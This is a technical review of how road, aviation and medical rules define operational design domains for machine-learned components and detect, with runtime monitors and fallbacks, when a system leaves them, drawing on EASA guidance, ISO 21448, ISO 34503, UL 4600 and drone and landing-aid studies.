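# Runtime detection of operating-domain exits in safety-critical machine learning: road, aviation and medical rules, and what transfers to general-purpose AI agents

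## What it means for a system to leave its operating domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system, or its machine-learned part, is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather for an automated car or certain patients for a diagnostic program. Engineers test the system under those conditions, and a regulator approves it based on those tests. A domain exit happens when actual conditions stop meeting the stated ones, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. Regulators and standards bodies for road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices have had to decide who should detect an exit and what should happen next. These questions are also open for general-purpose AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks their users choose. Nobody fixes those tasks or the agents' surroundings in advance.

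*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, a landing aid for small aeroplanes that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A camera under the wing photographs the view ahead six times a second. One neural network finds a runway in the image, a second extracts the runway's geometry from a small crop around it, and conventional software converts that geometry into the aircraft's position and its deviation from the correct descent path. The aid was a research prototype, but its designers specified the kind of operating limits that an approval would set. These include daytime with the sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility of at least 4 km, and a hard runway with visible markings between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away.

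If fog cuts visibility to 3 km during the approach, the aircraft has left the domain. The guidance on the display may still be right, but test results no longer support it. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or surroundings during operation and raises an alarm when something crosses a limit. It can fail by raising no alarm after an exit (a missed exit) or by raising one while the system is still inside its domain (a false alarm). After an alarm, a fallback takes over, which can be a human, a simpler controller or a planned stop. Here the pilot is the fallback and can land by eye or break off the approach. In automated driving, where there may be no driver to take over, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that the vehicle reaches when the trip cannot or should not continue.

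A system can leave its operating domain without anything going wrong, as test flights in Florida in March 2021 show. On the second flight, the crew kept flying approaches during and after sunset, outside the limits. As the light faded, the aid detected the runway from shorter distances, but still from more than one nautical mile away, and on one approach its guidance was useful even when the runway was barely visible. On the last landing, well outside the limits, the aid found no runway and gave no guidance. The aid was outside its operating domain in both cases, and its designers had not promised either result.

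The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same landing aid as a worked example in its concept paper on machine learning. In that paper, the operational domain (OD) covers the conditions of the whole system, and the ODD refines them for the learned part only. For the landing aid, the OD includes altitude, distance, time of day and weather, and the ODD adds properties of the camera image such as brightness and contrast.

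### Why test evidence stops at the boundary

An approval rests on tests, and tests are samples. Balduzzi and colleagues put this in the language of statistical learning theory. They treat the domain as a probability space $X$: all the inputs that can occur under the stated conditions, together with how often each one occurs. Write $E_{in}$ for the model's average error on its training data, and $E_{out}$ for its expected error over the whole of $X$, including images that nobody collected. A typical guarantee has the form

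$$P(E_{out} - E_{in} < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

With probability greater than $1-\delta$, the error on unseen inputs exceeds the measured error by less than $\varepsilon$. For a given $\delta$ and family of models, more data reduce $\varepsilon$ towards zero. But the guarantee holds only if the developers drew their data from $X$, and $E_{out}$ is an average over $X$ only. A million more photographs of runways in clear daylight would tighten the bound on error in clear daylight but would not bound the error in fog. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the model "could possibly have any behavior" for an input from outside $X$.

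The frequencies in $X$ also matter. If the tests included few approaches with a low sun, and a flying school lands mostly when the sun is low, the average error can move away from the tested figure even though every landing is within the limits.

How much performance falls outside the domain varies widely. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports flight-simulator results for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. A small neural network takes a camera image and outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading angle. Each network was trained on about 45,000 images of one runway in a single condition: morning, afternoon, overcast or night. The afternoon network had a squared error, combined over its two outputs, of 3.27 on afternoon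 test images. Its error was also 3.27 under overcast and rose to 3.91 in the morning and 68.90 at night, about 21 times the afternoon figure.

So a move to unfamiliar conditions cost nothing in one case and ruined the result in another, and the afternoon score alone could not have told anyone which to expect. Training on all four conditions together brought the night error down to 15.74, still far above that network's 3.73 in the afternoon. (These are simulated images of a single runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, so the ratios say little about real aircraft. The pattern is the point.)

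This is worse for machine learning than for much older equipment because there is no sign of trouble. A radio receiver out of range loses its signal, and the instrument can show that. A neural network of the kind Paul and colleagues used is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that produces two numbers for any image of the right size, whether it was taken at night or in the afternoon. No component has broken and the software is running correctly, so a conventional fault check finds nothing. Road-vehicle engineers treat such hazards under the heading of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards from what a system cannot do rather than from broken parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, is the standard for SOTIF.

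Designers can make a network estimate its own uncertainty, and sometimes that is enough to detect an exit from the domain. On two of the Florida approaches, a parallel runway came into view first, the aid's estimates became very uncertain, and it withheld guidance. But the uncertainty estimate is also a learned output, so designers need separate evidence that it is reliable outside the domain.

### Broken conditions, unfamiliar inputs and gaps in the statement

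The fog is an example of a broken condition. So is rain for a vehicle approved for dry roads, or a child patient for a diagnostic program meant for adults. Comparing a value with a limit is simple, but getting the value is difficult in practice. The landing aid's only external sensor is its camera, so it can't measure visibility directly. Checking the 4 km limit therefore requires a weather report, a pilot's judgement or a proxy such as image contrast.

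An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the model, can arrive while every listed condition holds and each measured value is within range. On the first Florida flight, in clear daytime weather, the landing aid briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the near and far ends of a runway. Looking for runways during cruise was part of the aid's job, and neither sun nor visibility was a problem. But the network that extracts runway geometry had learned only from crops that contain a runway, and Balduzzi and colleagues count false detections like this one as an important type of out-of-distribution input. "The image contains a runway" is arguably a stated condition too, and the river broke it. Image brightness and contrast would not reveal that breach, but a position fix and a runway database might.

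The simulator study has a similar pitfall. Before each image reaches the network, preprocessing shifts its pixel values so that they average 0.5. A check of average brightness after that step would give the same result at midnight as at noon, although the network's error differs greatly between the two.

The statement itself can also leave out something that matters. In the landing aid's limits, visibility means the distance at which a human observer can make out a large object. The test camera had a fixed aperture and a short maximum exposure, so its images came out darker than the scene looked to the eye. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see a runway the aid had not detected. The separate limit on the sun's height covers much of this gap. If the designers had written only the visibility limit, the statement could have held while the camera was taking in too little light.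 Paul and colleagues mention a less obvious possible omission, a change in the input data after someone updates or recalibrates a sensor.

In such a case, the system has left the conditions that the tests covered, which the statement was supposed to describe. It has not exited its operating domain as literally defined, because actual conditions still meet the stated ones. A monitor built from the statement cannot detect the departure, since it checks only the listed conditions, but a detector that compares inputs with the training data might. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) offers a finer classification of the data that a learned system can meet in operation and their effect on the wider system.

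Errors inside the domain are distinct from domain exits. Paul and colleagues point out that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary input it has not seen before. Even a perfect detector of domain exits would not detect this error.

### Who is in a position to notice

The system, its user, or the manufacturer watching many units in service could notice an exit. EASA's version of the landing aid involves all three. The system monitors its sensors, image characteristics and its own health, and it can disable its output or signal that the pilot should abandon the landing. The pilot sees the monitoring data on a display and makes every decision, because the aid only advises. To assess safety after release, the developer can record inputs to check whether they still match the design assumptions, and can compare outputs with satellite positioning or a radio landing system.

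The pilot, the system and the manufacturer detect different things. A pilot can see fog unaided and is unlikely to mistake a river for a runway, but has to be looking and has to know the limits. The system can check every frame, but only for what its designers equipped it to measure. Drift, a gradual change in operating data or performance, often shows up only across many landings, so detecting it usually falls to the manufacturer, after those landings are over.

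The engineers had switched off the out-of-distribution detector for the Florida flights because it was unfinished. It was therefore largely up to the people on board and those who later reviewed the recordings to notice inputs like the river.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard known as UL 4600, covers the safety case for autonomous vehicles. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and domain. The standard assumes operation without human supervision, so the safety case cannot rely on a watchful driver. For systems that do have human oversight, EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for training, alerts and a workable means of override.

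"Monitoring" can mean a requirement that the manufacturer study field data or a requirement that the vehicle stop itself. Stopping the vehicle protects the people on board now, whereas studying field data mostly protects those who travel later. Any comparison between sectors therefore has to specify who or what must act, and for which kind of exit.

### How binding the documents are

A law binds everyone it covers, and authorities can punish a breach. Under a type-approval rule, a manufacturer may not sell a type of vehicle until an authority has certified that it meets the technical requirements. A consensus standard comes from a committee, usually of companies, authorities and researchers, and following it is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it the expected way to comply. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), a commentary on an aviation development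 guideline, states that its contents "should not be construed to be regulatory requirements". Regulator guidance describes the evidence the regulator expects from applicants and normally leaves room for other ways of satisfying the regulator. EASA describes its concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance at this stage, but EASA can refer to the material in an individual certification project, and an applicant in that position would be unwise to treat it as optional.

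Aviation is partway from guidance to rules. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07. Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes this notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA also lists the existing regulations that the work affects, from aircrew licensing to aerodromes. EASA (2026) put a third issue of the concept paper out for comment.

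The industry standard is behind schedule. It has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because the European body EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment. The target for publication that month was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the end of December 2026.

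The AI Act, the aviation documents and the two road-vehicle standards compare as follows.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | In force 1 August 2024 | Law | Obligations apply in phases |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Regulator guidance | Published |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
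| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications, not binding | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
| EUROCAE ED-324 / SAE ARP6983 | Draft of August 2025 | Consensus standard once published | Draft, with publication due 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 21448, edition 1 | June 2022 | Consensus standard | Published, marked for revision |
| UL 4600, edition 3 | 2023 | Consensus standard | Most recent edition |

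## How the boundary of the domain is written down

A runtime monitor can check a condition only if the boundary statement contains a measurable quantity and a limit for it. "No heavy rain" contains neither, so it would have to be replaced with a condition such as "less than 4 mm of rain an hour", which a vehicle can check only if it can measure rainfall or receive a measurement from elsewhere. Road, aviation and medical documents differ in how far they replace verbal descriptions with numbers.

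### Road vehicles: a tree of permitted and excluded conditions

ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (2023), provides a common vocabulary for the ODDs of automated vehicles. It applies mainly to level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may need a driver to take over, and level 4 systems, which need no driver inside their domain. A level 5 system has an unlimited ODD, so it has no boundary to cross.

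The vocabulary is a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers things that stay in one place, such as zones, junctions and the drivable area with its lanes, signs, edges and surface. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though they change. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides further. For example, weather splits into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

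The developer then marks values in the tree as included, excluded or conditional. An ODD might include motorways, exclude roundabouts and allow rain only below a certain speed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this format for aircraft and defines its entries. The system has to work under every combination of included values. Where a value is excluded, the operator must not use the system or must switch it off. Developers assume that any unlisted attribute has no effect on the system, and they have to validate that assumption.

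ISO accepts that no practical definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle can meet. Spray from lorries, for example, counts as harmless if nobody lists it. ISO therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from two concepts that people often confuse with it. The target operational domain consists of the real conditions where someone plans to deploy the vehicle, and the current operational domain consists of the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The standard lets whoever defines the ODD choose the level of detail, and its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard even if the vehicle has no way to detect many of the attributes in its ODD.

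### Aviation: ranges and distributions for the learned part

The ODD used in road engineering is closest to EASA's OD, which also covers the whole system. EASA added a separate ODD for the learned part because conditions stated for a whole aircraft are too coarse to guide data collection and training. This ODD gives the range and distribution of each parameter (how often each value occurs). It also records where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

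For example, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi, with a camera and a neural network that looks for people on the landing site. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) gives the drone's OD as altitudes up to 100 m, speeds up to 15 m/s and camera angles up to 45° either way. The network's ODD covers only altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles up to 10°. From higher up, people fill too few pixels. At 80 m, the drone is therefore within its OD but the network is outside its ODD, and the right response may be to ignore the network and keep flying.

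Distributions are harder to monitor than ranges. One reading is enough to show that altitude is out of range, but it takes multiple readings to show that low altitudes have become more common than they were in training. Werner and colleagues list the expected distribution in its own column and the sensor that produces each value in another. Filling in the sensor column helps developers find conditions that have no sensor.

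### Kinds of data that a learned component can meet

Kaakai and colleagues sort ODD parameters into environmental ones outside the aircraft, operational ones such as altitude and speed, and ones that describe the system's health, such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor. They then classify the data points that can arrive in operation. Their example is a learned component used during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, altitude from −1,300 to 15,000 ft and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4. The component's model has a smaller ODD that starts at sea level, because there were too few data from lower airfields to train it. The surrounding software therefore has to handle take-offs from below sea level without passing those inputs to the model.

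| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model | Would a check of the limits find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, with correct data | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nothing to find |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Yes |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Yes |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Yes |
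| Inlier | Outside the ODD, but moved inside by a data error | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft | No |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | No |

Some corner cases are impossible even though each value is within its own range. For example, an aircraft can't be standing still for take-off at 15,000 ft, because no runway is that high. This case is outside the ODD, but a monitor that checks altitude and Mach number separately would accept it. To reject it, the monitor must also check the dependency between the two.

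Detecting inliers needs a second, independent measurement, because an altimeter with the same scaling error would agree with the first. Novelty data are harder to detect. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so a given Mach number corresponds to a higher true airspeed in warmer air, but the ODD has no temperature parameter. The model therefore treats the input as ordinary and produces an answer that fits a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues argue that runtime monitoring may be unable to detect such data, because if designers had known how to detect the missing feature, they would have made it a parameter. They allow one exception, when the model's output falls outside its permitted range.

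That argument is partly true by definition, but the warm-air case gives it some support. Comparing inputs with the training data would not detect the warm air, because Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft are ordinary inputs. Such a comparison can work only if the missing condition affects the input, as darkness affects a photograph.

Alarms can also show that the boundary is too tight. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the component was meant for these aircraft too, the outliers show that a requirement is missing, and the developers should extend the range to Mach 0.5 and gather evidence for the extension.

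### Medical devices: a boundary made of patients and equipment

Makers of medical devices rarely use the term ODD, and the nearest equivalent is the intended use, together with the instructions on which patients the device is for, which equipment it works with and how staff should acquire the image or signal. For example, the documents for a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina might restrict it to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of eye disease, to one model of camera, and to sharp images with a stated field of view.

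Much of a medical boundary consists of facts about the patient that the input does not contain. The program could read the camera model from the image file and estimate sharpness from the pixels, but it would need the patient's record for age and earlier diagnoses. If it has no access to the record, or the record is incomplete, the clinic has to apply the limits on age and diagnoses before anyone takes a photograph.

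### From a sentence to a check

Suppose a camera-based landing aid is approved for "daylight, visibility above 5 km". For each of these two conditions, engineers have to choose a signal, a threshold, an error margin and a rule for missing data.

"Daylight" can be defined in more than one way. Under aviation rules, night commonly starts when the sun is 6° below the horizon, but the landing aid that Daedalean tested with the FAA needed the sun to be at least 5° above it. The sun's height changes by at most 15° an hour, so daylight ends at least 44 minutes earlier each evening under the second definition. Checking the 5° limit doesn't require a light sensor, because software can calculate the sun's height from a clock and the aircraft's position.

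For visibility, say the airport has a sensor that can be wrong by 10% in either direction. Let $V$ be the true visibility and $\hat V$ the reading:

$$0.9\,V \le \hat V \le 1.1\,V$$

With an alarm threshold of 5 km, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm when the true visibility was only about 4.5 km. To guarantee $V > 5$ km, the monitor has to require $\hat V > 5.5$ km. With this higher threshold, false alarms can occur at any true visibility from 5 to 6.1 km.

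If the monitor treats a missing reading as "no violation", it will raise no alarm when a broken radio link leaves it unable to check the condition. It is safer to use the last value for a limited time, based on how quickly the condition can change, and then raise the alarm. A light aircraft flying at 100 knots needs more than three minutes to travel far enough to change the sun's height by 0.1°, so using a slightly old position barely affects the calculated height. Fog can drift over a runway in minutes, so a routine airport report issued every half hour may be badly out of date.

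| | Daylight | Visibility above 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Sun's height, calculated from clock and position | Reading from the airport's sensor |
| Stated limit | 5° above the horizon | 5 km |
| Largest error | 0.1° | 10% of the true value |
| Alarm at or below | 5.1° | 5.5 km |
| If data are missing | Use the last position for 3 minutes, then alarm | Use the last reading for 5 minutes, then alarm |

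Even this leaves a gap, because the sensor measures visibility beside the runway, while the camera looks down through the air along the approach. The original phrase did not specify a place or direction, so somebody has to decide what place and direction were meant.

### Generating the monitor from a formal model

Translating every limit by hand is slow and error-prone. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta et al., 2024) describes how much of this work was automated at DLR. An expert uses a graphical tool to build a tree of conditions modelled on ISO 34503. The full ranges in the tree form the OD, and the expert selects narrower ranges from them as the ODD. The tool exports the result as a structured text file, which a second program turns into a specification in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams.

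The program declares an input for every parameter and writes a trigger, a condition that raises an alarm, for every limit. One resulting line is `trigger alt < 200.0 "alt lower bound exceeded"`. The model can also contain warning limits inside the real ones. The drone's person detector works between 20 and 50 m, and the warnings come at 25 and 45 m.

The generated limits of 200 and 230 are the original 20 and 50 m plus 180 m for the height of the ground, because the drone's log records height above sea level. The log also uses millimetres where the model uses metres. Someone has to correct for these differences and match each name in the model by hand to the right column among dozens of log files. If they pick the wrong column or offset, the monitor can be wrong even when the automatic translation is flawless.

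A fixed offset is also correct only over flat ground. In the later version of the drone's monitor, Torens, Jünger and colleagues subtracted the terrain height at each position, using an elevation map. The altitude check then depends on both the map and the satellite receiver.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues tested the generated specifications on logs from real drone flights and from simulated Boeing 737 flights in which a script pushed the aircraft out of its permitted ranges. The monitor flagged violations in the logs, which shows that the process works from model to alarm, but the trial did not measure how often the monitor missed an exit or raised a false alarm. The same specifications can run on board because RTLola also compiles to ordinary program code.

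### The coverage problem

Each parameter in the boundary also adds to the testing. Dividing each of $k$ parameters into $m$ bins splits the ODD into $m^k$ cells, one for each combination. Ten parameters with five bins each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ cells. At one simulated test per second, testing every cell once would take 113 days, and an eleventh parameter would raise that to 565. A monitor built from the limits raises no alarm in an untested cell, because the cell is inside the boundary.

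EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD but does not prescribe how to demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose merging related parameters, removing combinations that are impossible or harmless, and requiring at least one test in every remaining cell. They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables, which together make 55,296,000 cells: the height difference between the aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values).

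Two simplifications reduce this to 192,000. The researchers put the previous advice into a single bin, because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios.

Physics removes more. The aircraft with the system can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or 53.3 ft per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 ft vertically. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest height difference that can still end in one is, in feet,

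$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 633 ft, and anything beyond it needs no test. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole 1,500 ft range needs testing. The researchers also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

They then counted how many of these cells their existing simulations had visited. The 1.97 million rows of data fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). After the physical constraints were applied, 76,416 cells still needed testing, and the simulations had visited 2,001 of them (2.62%). More than two thirds of the visited cells were therefore ones that did not need testing. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of the 74,415 remaining empty cells is useful because developers can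 either run new scenarios to fill them or shrink the ODD so that the monitor raises an alarm there.

Most of the reduction comes from the two simplifications, and the one about the other aircraft holds only while that aircraft flies level. If it can climb or descend, its vertical speed has to be added back as a variable, which multiplies the number of cells by 32 before any constraints are applied. The test for "moving apart" would also have to change, since it uses only one aircraft's vertical speed. The study has no results for a large ODD with many interacting parameters, where a reduction is needed most.

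There is also a dispute over whether to fill every cell. Treating all cells equally spends effort on combinations that almost never occur, so some software testers prefer to sample situations in proportion to how often they expect them to occur. That gives a better estimate of average reliability but can leave rare, dangerous cells empty. Stefani and colleagues would let developers drop very unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees. They also stress that a cell counts as "covered" after one visit, even if the system gave the wrong advice there.

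DLR researchers want to join the two lines of work. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, by Torens and Gupta, describes a framework that generates both the test scenarios and the monitor from one model of the ODD. It uses a simulator that can produce rain, snow, fog and different daylight. Full coverage is one of the framework's goals.

### Conditions that no onboard sensor measures

The OD of DLR's drone includes "daylight conditions" and "good weather". The drone's ODD monitor checks altitude, speed, camera angle and position, for which the drone has sensors, but not daylight or weather. Torens, Gupta and colleagues list cloudiness and "urban environment" as other conditions that are hard to measure directly. They also point out that a formal ODD can include cobblestones even if no sensor on the vehicle can tell them from concrete.

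One remedy is to measure a proxy, so a second monitor on the drone calculates the brightness, colour saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image. Low saturation may indicate haze. But a dark image can result from dusk, a dark surface or a badly set camera. The drone's position is also used as a proxy. The designers restricted flights to a small part of an airfield, where the background is uniform, because grass, trees and cars would make the images harder to interpret. A position check can confirm that the drone is over the airfield, but it can't detect that the ground looks different from the training images, for example because of snow.

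Designers can also combine several measurements into one condition. An ODD language that Torens, Gupta and colleagues cite defines light rain by droplet size and rain rate, so a monitor can identify it from those two measurements. When nobody knows the right formula, a program might learn it, but designers then need evidence that its predictions are accurate. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) presents a framework for learning a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of available observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

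Information about other conditions has to come from outside the vehicle, either from a weather service or from a person who checks before departure. This works better for conditions that change slowly than for a rain shower during the approach. Developers can also include the full variety of a condition in the training and test data, so the boundary doesn't need to restrict it. Werner and colleagues note that developers may need to record the weather in camera images only while collecting data, since the model never receives it as a separate input.

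If none of this shows whether a required condition holds, Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the operator cannot safely use the learned component. A sensor failure during the flight has the same effect, because nothing on board can then establish whether the aircraft is still inside its domain.

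## Road vehicles: SOTIF, UL 4600 and the approval rules

Three kinds of document deal with road vehicles that leave their operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448 provides a method for finding out whether an exit could cause harm. UL 4600 lists what a developer must argue, with evidence, before calling a vehicle acceptably safe. The UN and EU approval rules are law in the places that apply them, and they are the most detailed of the three. They specify what a vehicle must recognise, whom it must warn and how long it must wait before it stops.

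### ISO 21448: an exit as part of a chain of causes

ISO (2022) describes harm as the end of a chain of causes that starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition in the traffic situation that sets off a reaction in the system. This condition activates a functional insufficiency, either a gap in the specification or a technical limit such as a sensor's range. The insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, which creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on what else is on the road and whether someone can regain control in time.

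In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is inaccurate perception. ISO 26262, the older standard on faults in vehicle electronics, doesn't cover this case because no part has failed.

An ODD exit fits the same model. Suppose a car's ODD excludes heavy rain and the car drives into a cloudburst at 110 km/h. The rain is the triggering condition, the camera's shortened range is the insufficiency, and driving too fast for that range is the hazardous behaviour. If engineers add a rain detector that slows or stops the car, harm requires a second weakness that makes the detector miss the rain. ISO calls an insufficiency "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour and "multiple-point" if it does so only in combination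 with others. A monitor can therefore turn a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one. This helps little if the detector uses the same camera as the driving software, since the rain can degrade both at once.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: confirm by testing | Area 2: reduce by changing the design or restricting its use |
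| Unknown | Area 4: no action possible until someone finds them | Area 3: search for them and show that few remain |

Spray from lorries that blinds a sensor belongs in area 3 if nobody has anticipated it. Once a test drive reveals the problem, it moves to area 2, and the developer can improve the sensor or exclude spray from the ODD. An ODD limit reduces risk only if something enforces it, so the car must either avoid roads with spray or detect the spray and respond safely.

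ISO 21448 groups the possible design measures under system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. An ODD limit is a functional restriction, and a monitor that prompts the driver to take over is a way of handing over authority.

The standard does not require a detector of ODD exits. Its scope is "a general argument framework and guidance on measures", and the developer has to show that no unreasonable risk remains. Its definition of fallback gives an ODD exit as an example of something that can lead to hazardous behaviour and requires a response by the driver, but does not say how the driver would learn of the exit. According to a note on misuse, a driver who activates an automated system outside the ODD given in the user manual is misusing it, whether or not the car has a positioning component that would prevent this. The drafters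 evidently expected some cars to have such a component and others not.

The freedom this leaves developers depends on the level of automation. At levels 1 and 2 the driver watches the road throughout, so a developer might argue that the driver will notice the rain. At level 4 the system performs its own fallback, so a developer would probably struggle to argue that the vehicle is safe in unexpected rain if nothing on board or in a control centre can detect it.

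The first edition also added a clause on the period after release, when the manufacturer watches for SOTIF problems in the field and resolves them.

### UL 4600: a duty to argue about what the ODD excludes

UL 4600 assesses the developer's argument. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle. Each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, these range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The prompts come in four grades:

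- **Mandatory:** the safety case has to address the topic.
- **Required:** the developer can leave the topic out only if it cannot apply, such as a machine-learning prompt for a vehicle without machine learning.
- **Highly recommended:** the developer can depart from the prompt but has to record a good reason.
- **Recommended:** the prompt is optional.

The most important rule for domain exits, found in the standard's scope, is that a developer who excludes a difficult condition from the ODD must argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk (UL, 2023). In one of the standard's examples, the ODD excludes snow, but the vehicle can still meet unforecast snow during a trip. The developer therefore argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and also needs evidence that snow is so rare in the deployment area that the extra risk from occasional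 stops in a lane is acceptable.

Both halves of that argument are necessary. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and stationary driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo have obstructed traffic in San Francisco. The argument also depends on the place. Evidence from a city with one snowfall every few years would not support it if the company moved the same vehicles to a city with thirty a year, even if the software and the written ODD stayed the same.

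The other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps and a geofence (a virtual boundary on a map) keep the vehicle away from them. But a paved road can lose its markings during resurfacing while still open to traffic, and a map surveyed earlier won't show the change. The developer therefore also has to argue that the company identifies such roads quickly.

### What an argument about exits looks like

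*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which does not come from UL, gives a worked example of part of a safety case for automated lorries that travel between freight hubs. The top claim is that a lorry does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. It rests on claims that the system classifies the ODD parameters correctly, that it correctly concludes from them that an exit has happened, and that this conclusion leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving action that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

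In heavy snowfall, the lorry would have to recognise the snowfall as heavy, compare it with what its ODD permits, and then start and complete the manoeuvre. Each step needs its own evidence, such as the detection rate for heavy snowfall and the share of manoeuvres that actually reached a minimal risk condition. The steps multiply. If the system recognises heavy snow in 95% of cases, draws the right conclusion in 99% of those, and completes the manoeuvre in 98% of the remainder, the whole chain works in

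$$0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.92$$

or 92% of exits. (The percentages are invented for illustration.) A developer who reported only the 98% would be describing the fallback as if every exit triggered it.

A missed exit may have no immediate effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle that has left its ODD without detecting the exit and can still drive normally, but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a component then failed, the vehicle might stop safely only by luck. According to the same paper, a vehicle near a boundary could cross it many times without detecting any of the crossings, for example where the ODD ends at a single sharp value.

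### Exits that nobody foresaw

Unseasonal snow is a condition the developer has listed, but other causes of ODD exits are less predictable. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, discusses them in *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020). A tornado or a completely new type of vehicle can force a car out of its ODD with almost no warning, even if the car has been operating correctly. Koopman thinks an incomplete ODD may be acceptable as long as the vehicle can always tell when something has forced it out.

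This condition is hard to meet. If Kaakai and colleagues are right about novelty data in aircraft, a vehicle with an incomplete ODD cannot always detect an exit, and people will discover at least some of these exits only afterwards.

UL 4600 deals with this partly through safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides introducing the standard, say these indicators check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. After an alert, the developer should find and fix the root cause, which may be in the vehicle, the training data or the operating procedures. The number of unforecast snowfalls per year would be a suitable indicator for the snow argument, which depends on that number being small.

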